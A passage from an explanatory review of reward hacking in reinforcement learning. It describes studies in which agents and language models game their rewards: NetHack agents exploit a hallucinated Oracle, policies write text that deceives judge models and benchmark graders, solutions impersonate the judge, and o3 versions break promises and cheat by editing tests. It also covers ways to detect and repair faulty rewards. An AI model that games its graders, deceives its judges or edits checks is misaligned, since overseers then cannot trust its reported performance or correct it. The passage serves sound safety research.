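Higuchi and colleagues worked out this trade-off for a simplified case in which the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in random data. Lowering the penalty weight concentrates the policy on high rewards but also amplifies the reward model's errors, so only a limited range of weights works well. The range is narrower when an earlier, imperfect reward model is used to decide which examples matter in training the current one.

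Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimisation as a shift in the data. The reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs, but then has to score outputs that differ more and more from those as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents, trained on labels collected only at the start, were an early case of this shift.

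A KL penalty limits this movement, but a policy may not need to move far to exploit errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. Suppose one outcome in a million has no true value but a proxy reward of 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 100 in average proxy reward for a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policy can always reach a very high proxy reward this way with almost no gain in true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the best policy under a KL penalty does increase the true value.

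A feedback model that scores from 0 to 1 can't make an enormous error. But its errors are often tied to particular behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Such errors aren't independent of the true value, so the reassuring result doesn't apply.

### Errors that do little harm, and some that help

Some mistakes in the reward hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by analysing how training shifts a policy step by step. In the simplest version of their model, the push towards an outcome at any moment is

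push = current frequency × (reward − current average reward)

Training makes an outcome rarer if it scores below the average, whether slightly or far below. If the average is 0.4, it makes little difference whether the feedback model gives a failed attempt 0.1 or 0.3.

Shang and colleagues' result implies that an error on a very rare outcome is also benign over a fixed amount of training, because the push is proportional to the outcome's frequency. The blocked camera started at one attempt in a thousand and still took over because the KL formula describes the policy at the end of a complete optimisation. The highest frequency at which the guarantee holds falls exponentially with the length of training, so a rare flaw may go unnoticed in a short trial and still dominate a long run.

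The beneficial errors concern mediocre outcomes. In one of their experiments, the best outcome had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts with the mediocre outcome at 30% and the best one at 1%. The average reward is then −0.44, and the pushes are

- mediocre: 0.30 × (0.8 + 0.44) ≈ 0.37
- best: 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) ≈ 0.014

The push towards the mediocre outcome is about 26 times as strong. In such a case, the policy can end up producing almost nothing else and stop improving, because the best outcome has become too rare to influence training much. When the researchers gave the mediocre outcome an incorrect reward of −1, the policy learned to produce the best one directly.

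The same mechanism can make a moderate score for a failure harmful. If the robot initially put the wrong object in the box far more often than the right one, scoring that failure 0.7 could stall training for a long time, even though success scores 0.8.

Shang and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to write answers that satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. They compared a reward of 0.5 for each constraint with a reward of 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. But with some pairs of unequal difficulty, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed with the stricter reward.

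Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, counts every mistake equally. In one experiment, researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy. They also tried a modified measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the inferior answer scores below the policy's average. The modified measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The experiment used scores from another reward model as a stand-in for the true scores.

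Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a similar trap in small grid worlds, where the agent sees one reward and a hidden one measures what the designer wants. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to keep collecting the same reward, even after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward, which rose, but the hidden reward didn't improve and sometimes fell. They think the models were competent enough to find a rewarding habit early and settled into it before trying anything safer. Larger models (up to 14 billion parameters) and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem. People had written these rewards as code, so the problem isn't specific to AI feedback.

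### The Oracle in NetHack

The Motif agents that found the Oracle in about 30% of NetHack games had trained on both Motif's reward and the task's own. When the researchers at Mila looked at how these agents played, they found that the agents almost never went past the first level, although the Oracle lives below the fifth. They had learned the following routine:

1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster that contains a hallucinogen.
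2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse. While the agent hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other characters.
3. It finds another monster and doesn't attack, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the game at some point displays this monster as the Oracle.

The success check only tested whether a character next to the agent looked like the Oracle, so it recorded the task as complete and gave the agent the full reward of 50.

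Agents trained on the task's reward alone did not find this exploit. Mila calls the problem misalignment by composition, in which an agent behaves as intended when it optimises either of two rewards alone but becomes misaligned when it optimises both together. On this account, a designer could test each reward separately, find nothing wrong and still get a misaligned agent by combining them.

The term makes the task's reward sound better than it was, though. It was faulty from the beginning because it counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one. Agents trained on it alone made no real progress, so they had little chance to discover the fault. Motif's reward made them capable enough to find it. That reward favoured killing monsters, and two of its most highly rewarded messages offered the player a corpse to eat. An agent with these habits is probably much more likely to eat a yellow mold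 by accident. After the first success, the task's reward could reinforce the rest of the routine, especially as the researchers gave it a weight of 10 and Motif's reward a weight of 0.1.

Rewording the prompt was enough to remove the exploit. The Mila team rewrote Llama 2's prompt with nearly the same meaning, then collected new labels and trained new agents. These agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. According to the team, the new wording changed some of the preferences, which changed the reward and then the behaviour. The effect depends on the task, since the same rewording made no significant difference when the agents played for the game score, which they could raise in many ways. A designer who compared the two prompts, or even the two sets of labels, would have had little chance of predicting which prompt would lead to the exploit.

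The team also ran a control in which finding the Oracle counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved this version, but less often. They could therefore do the task as intended, but the 30% success rate had overstated how well. The control also fixed the fault, but only because someone had watched the agents play and knew what to exclude. The exploit couldn't show up in the success rate, which came from the same faulty check as the reward.

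### When the trained policy deceives its judges

In NetHack, the language model's judgements helped an agent exploit a faulty program. A policy can also exploit the judgements themselves. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale reported a controlled test of whether a feedback model that reasons before scoring is a safer source of reward than one that scores directly (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

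They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, as a reference in place of human judgement. The experiment had three stages:

1. The reference model scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce these scores. Some gave only a score. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating the reference model's reasoning.
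3. Three language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the smaller judges' scores. The reference model then scored their answers to 1,000 new instructions.

With judges that gave only a score, reward hacking appeared every time. The policies' scores from their own judge rose towards the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference model eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from the reference model kept rising too.

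The judges' accuracy before training gave no warning of this difference. The table shows how closely several of them agreed with the reference model on a separate test, where 100 means perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies trained on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with the reference model's marking criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
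| 8B, reasoning not copied from the reference model | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference model | 85.9 | Reference scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference model | 89.3 | Reference scores kept rising |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference model slightly less than the 14B judge that gave only scores, but the reference model rated the policies trained with the 4B judge far higher. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies trained with a judge that wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer did better on average than those trained with a judge that wrote about 200, and a judge that wrote about 40 led to the worst reward hacking of the three.

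The reference model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then shot up, which suggested that the policies had discovered a new strategy. The researchers read more than 100 answers by a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same strategy in all of them. Instead of doing what the user asked, the policy wrote text designed to convince the judge that its answer deserved a high score. The reference model still gave such answers high scores after the researchers had repeatedly added warnings against these tricks to its instructions. Without reading the answers, the researchers could have concluded from the scores that reasoning judges solve the problem.

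The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training and compares answers in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the creative-writing questions, this 8B policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical questions, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those and 90.8% on creative writing. Policies trained from the other two base models did not do as well on the benchmark. All the judges date from 2025, and newer ones may resist this strategy.

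Liu and colleagues attribute the reasoning judges' advantage to the detailed supervision they received, since judges that learned to reason without the reference model's example led to ordinary reward hacking. But a judge that imitates the reference model's reasoning probably also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to deceive the judge also learns to deceive the reference model. If so, the rising scores show only that the two models share a weakness. The experiment was revealing because people eventually read the answers. A designer who relied on a stronger model for the final check would have reported a success.

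### Learning to aim at the grader's approval

A language model may learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, rather than just a single exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developer's aims whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

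The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Any difference in the copies' behavior therefore shows whose wishes the model follows.

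The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

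| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty caused most of the change. A grader who rewards honesty may therefore get honest behaviour, but that honesty depends on what the model believes about the grader. It may disappear when the model thinks that nobody is checking or that the grader wants something else. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same widening gap.

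The researchers also used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was weak or uncertain on some of the tasks.

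To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose aims they already knew. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but was less reliable for one trained to please users. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. On one question of coding style, a belief about the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

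The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have had side effects. The documents described an automated code grader rather than a language model that judges behaviour, but the incentive is much the same, because a policy that can anticipate its judge gains from doing so on every task. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model of training, suggests that more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely. The concern applies mainly to agents built on language models. A NetHack policy that starts from random actions can exploit its reward, but it has no prior knowledge of graders.

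Evidence is mixed on whether learned reward hacking leads to other misconduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more deceptive about its tool use during training, while a comparison model became less deceptive. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic found that reward hacking led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors, but its title reports a case of hacking without such severe misconduct.

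## Checking and repairing the reward

A designer can check a reward for mistakes before, during or after training. Early checks take little time or compute, because rewriting a prompt needs almost none compared with a training run, but they cover only behaviour that somebody has already recorded or imagined. Later checks cover what the agent has learned to do.

### Before training

The usual first check is to compare the feedback model's judgements with human labels on a sample. This catches a confusing prompt, a model that lacks domain knowledge, or a caption that leaves out the decisive event. It doesn't show how the remaining mistakes will affect a policy. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agreement scores didn't predict which judges would lead to reward hacking.

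Without labelled data, the designer can check the reward by having a second model score the same behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports such a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,100 responses per environment. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 when two sets of scores rank the responses in opposite orders to 1 when the rankings are identical. When the reward came from a small Llama model prompted with a one-sentence description of what the user wanted to hear, its ranking matched Claude's only moderately (0.44). GPT-4.1 mini, which scored a more concrete criterion, matched Claude better (0.75), though the choice of model may explain part of the difference. Low agreement suggests that the prompt is too vague, while high agreement is weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because two models can make the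 same mistake.

Looking at the highest-scored behaviours takes less time than labelling a random sample, and it covers the behaviour that training will favour. In Motif, this would have revealed that the reward favoured weapons, but not that an agent would learn to wait for a hallucinated Oracle.

A designer can also run a reward program on invented episodes, but this finds only the loopholes that the designer has thought of.

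### Measures for comparing reward functions

A measure of how far apart two reward functions are should ignore changes, such as rescaling, that don't affect which behaviour the functions favour. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distance measures that do this. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. A designer would want this guarantee, but it requires the correct reward function for comparison, so the measure is mainly useful in benchmarks, where one already exists.

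Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaced the correct reward with a person's ranking of a few trajectories, meaning recorded episodes. Their trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) is a form of Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

TAC = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

In their example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A reckless driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks reckless driving above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If the reward for a crash were −100 instead, the reckless driver would average −1 and TAC would rise to 1.

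The coefficient doesn't change when the designer rescales the reward. It also doesn't change when the designer adds potential-based shaping, provided the trajectories being compared have the same starting conditions. In a small grid world, results from 12 trajectories correlated closely with results from 1,200. The trajectories still have to cover different kinds of behaviour, because the designer can't discover that a reward favours reckless driving from a set that contains none.

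Eleven practitioners tested TAC by choosing between pairs of reward functions. They picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93 to 95% of the time when they also saw TAC. The ranking used to compute TAC came from the task's performance measure, so the study assumed an expert who never makes mistakes.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with real human preferences, in which practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen TAC, and in 20% if not. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with TAC, practitioners made 44 adjustments on average, so the researchers also built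 Soft-TAC, a smooth version that can be used directly as a training loss for a reward model. It matched or beat the standard loss on three control tasks.

TAC can also grade methods for producing rewards. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), one established method scored 0.88 on a running task but only 0.35 on a standing task, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) graded reward programs that Gemini 3 wrote from descriptions without seeing any training results. Some of the descriptions came from a model that had read the correct reward's code, so those were more detailed than most people could write.

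With these descriptions, the programs scored a perfect 1.00 when the aim was to maximise the average speed of traffic. They scored 0.17 when the aim was to balance speed against safe distances, and 0.21 when it was to give insulin with as little health risk as possible. With no description of the aim, the insulin programs scored 0.16.

Having the model make comparisons raised TAC on the insulin task to 0.84, but TAC reached only 0.20 on the traffic task with two aims. The model first chose a few quantities to measure, then compared imagined outcomes that differed in at most two of them, and a program worked out the weights that fitted these comparisons.

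TAC gives every pair the same weight, which can hide a serious error. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, so a reward that orders one pair wrongly still has a TAC of 64/66, or 0.97. If the error is to rank a harmful behaviour above the best one, a policy that maximises the reward will choose the harmful one.

### During training

While the agent trains, the designer can plot the proxy reward against a ground-truth measure not used in training. If the reward rises while the ground-truth measure falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes this comparison. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts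 was the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

The reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The policy had learned to impersonate the judge or another reviewer in comments within its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

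Testing the policy on new problems would not have exposed this if the same judge had marked them, because the reward rose on those too. The gap between rewards on training and new problems was smaller when the model trained with the judge than when it trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

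A short probe run is a version of this check that takes less compute. The 500-episode runs in Wang and colleagues' repair loop could reveal an agent that collects small bonuses and never finishes, though the warnings were sometimes wrong. A probe is much less useful for catching exploits that an agent takes longer to discover, like the one that misled Liu and colleagues' judges.

### Debate training

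Kenton and colleagues reduced the reward hacking by adding a critic, which attacks each solution before the judge decides:

1. The policy writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight verdicts. If six accept the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
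4. Training updates the model on its work in both roles.

After training, the designer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters because a designer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

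Slower learning may explain some of this stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held up for many steps after that, which slow learning alone doesn't explain well.

The critic also learned to sway the judge. It was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It behaved the same way when prompted to argue against every solution. Some of its criticisms identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic insisted that the solution contained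 a catastrophic flaw.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long ones, and accuracy collapsed. The word limit fixed this, but it also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a dishonest critic because only the solver's answer matters, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. People still had to notice the critic's exploit and restrict it by hand. They could have noticed it without knowing the correct answers, because the critic was winning nearly every time.

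The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. A rebuttal by the solver raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge reached with a single critique. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from rebuttals, but in its experiments the critic was free to agree and the debaters were not trained.

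Two simpler changes made the results worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy learned to exploit it faster. Comparisons gave Motif and its successors their most dependable rewards, so this preliminary result suggests that a format that suits one kind of agent may not suit another. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the policy still eventually exploited the judge.

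### A failure that two checks miss

Accuracy in mathematics eventually fell, so comparing answers with the correct ones revealed the problem. In October, *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described a failure that grows while the success rate also rises.

In their main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it already stood partly open. If the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%. Each training run then consisted of 5,040 attempts, followed by a test on 512 fixed starting conditions. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

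| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own recipe, based on progress | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of how far the drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise of 1.6 in the last row could be due to chance. The comparison between the first and last rows uses five training runs for each, and both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs.

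Even the gain in success looks better than it was. Across a larger set of eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but the robot also opened the upper drawer in about half of the extra successes. With the simulator's measure, it did so in only a quarter of them.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on it without further training, 120 times for each kind of reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% for policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure. The success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's measure, so a designer who tracked only that rate would have concluded that Robometer was working.

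### How the average hides the failure

Robometer had also passed a test before training. Luo and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. This measure, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Robometer scored 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

Of the 424 failures in this test, 352 were attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count. Successes outscored these 91.4% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, which successes outscored only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures:

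(352 / 424) × 0.914 + (72 / 424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.850

The easy failures are so numerous that they largely determine the score. Even a model that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success would have scored 0.76.

Training then made both successes and wrong-object failures more common, because their scores of 0.64 and 0.61 were well above the policy's average of 0.32. These two outcomes replaced the low-scoring failures, as in the cup example in the previous section.

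Changing the instruction would have exposed the fault before training. When Luo and colleagues rescored the recordings with "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, compared with 0.60 for wrong-object failures. Robometer evidently recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named, and RoboReward made the same mistake.

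Looking at the highest-scored attempts would also have helped. When the researchers repeated the experiment from a second starting policy, 13 of the top 16 attempts were wrong-object failures. A short probe run would not have helped much, because after a quarter of the training, wrong-object failures had risen by only 0.7 percentage points, or three or four attempts out of 512.

### Testing the reward on the starting policy

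Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more frequent.

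The fourth step depends on which outcomes can replace each other. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. In the second task, by contrast, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy was the direct alternative to stacking the target.

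Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when the decoy occupied that position:

| Position that Robometer favoured | Average score, decoy stacks | Average score, target stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
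| Held the target | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

They fixed both predictions before training. A third prediction, for a mixture of near-red and blue decoys, also held. In the second row, decoy stacks scored well above the 0.34 average of all attempts, so a designer who used the rule for the drawer task would have raised a false alarm. The check therefore requires some understanding of how the policy makes its choices.

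The researchers' predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. Four of the studies used the same drawer and starting policy, so the nine were not independent tests.

The check also has two limits that more studies wouldn't remove. Somebody has to name the failure in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it already. A flaw that appears in one attempt in a thousand has only about a 40% chance of showing up in 512 attempts. An exploit that the agent develops during training, like the one in NetHack, would never show up.

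### Putting the other objects back

To repair the reward, Luo and colleagues removed the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they restored the recorded positions for each of the eight frames given to Robometer, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the new frames. If an attempt had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, these frames seemed to show no progress.

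With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the simulator's measure. In the stacking task with the favoured decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the real robot, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. When the researchers redrew the frames without moving anything back, the failures increased as before.

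A more obvious rule cancelled the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm. It did badly because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer at least that far, so nearly all of them lost their reward. Successes fell to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires no labels, only a simulator that can put objects back and a list of the objects the instruction names. But with this repair, the reward no longer reflects side effects. For example, if the robot opens the right drawer and knocks over a vase, the redrawn frames show the vase standing.

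If labels are available, a designer can train a small classifier to recognise success and use it as the reward. Luo and colleagues did this from their second starting policy, using 384 labelled attempts, and success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. Such a classifier works only for the task it was trained on.

### After training

Counting outcomes by type revealed the problem with the drawers. A success rate puts every failure in one category, so it can't distinguish a robot that fails harmlessly from one that does something else. The count depends on a definition, so the designer should check that the result holds when the definition changes. Luo and colleagues varied the 20 mm limit between 5 and 50 mm and found much the same difference between the rewards.

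Counts cover only the categories someone has chosen, so to find an unexpected failure, a person has to watch the agent or read what it writes. Researchers found both the hallucinated Oracle and the text that deceived Liu and colleagues' judges this way.

The number of episodes to watch depends on how rare the failure is. If it occurs in 5% of episodes, a designer who watches 20 videos has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and watching 60 raises the chance to 95%. If it occurs in 1% of episodes, the designer needs about 300 videos for a 95% chance. The failure must also be visible in the video. More videos from the same camera would not have exposed the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

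A model can watch far more videos than a person can. In *RDA* (2026), a system in which language models design rewards, GPT-4.1 scores five videos of each trained policy against the instruction, four times each. *RDA* uses GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5 as the evaluator to reduce the risk of bias between the models that generate the reward and evaluate the result. But both models come from OpenAI and may share biases, and repeated scoring evens out only random variation. Robometer and RoboReward both build on Qwen3-VL, and both failed to tell the drawers apart. Using one to audit a policy trained on the other's rewards would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

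### What people do, and what they can still check

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI models to provide much of the reward for training their successors. In their view, people would stop evaluating individual outputs and instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. In DeepMind's experiments, this meant writing the prompts, noticing that long critiques were winning and imposing the word limit.

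In robotics, people can also label small samples. The check on the starting policy takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, whereas labelling a whole training run would take 5,040. At half a minute per video, one person could label 512 attempts in a little over four hours. TAC takes even less work if a dozen well-chosen trajectories are enough for the task.

In many of these cases, "no ground truth" only means that no program records the outcome. A person watching can see which drawer the robot opened, so a designer can still compare scores with human labels, count failures by type and audit the trained policy. However, people can check only a sample of the attempts.

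Checking the reward is much harder when people can't reliably judge the outcome either, as with a long research report or a large piece of software whose faults may appear years later. A designer can still test whether the feedback model is consistent by swapping the order of two options, rewriting an answer in a different tone or changing the instruction. These tests can show that the model is unreliable, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

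Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the ground truth. This would catch errors that only the weaker judge makes. But Liu and colleagues' policies also fooled the reference model and GPT-4.1.

The remaining option is to test the whole method on a similar task with known answers, which is why DeepMind used mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder for a judge to detect on subjective questions. They think the most important open question about their method is whether debate still helps on such questions.
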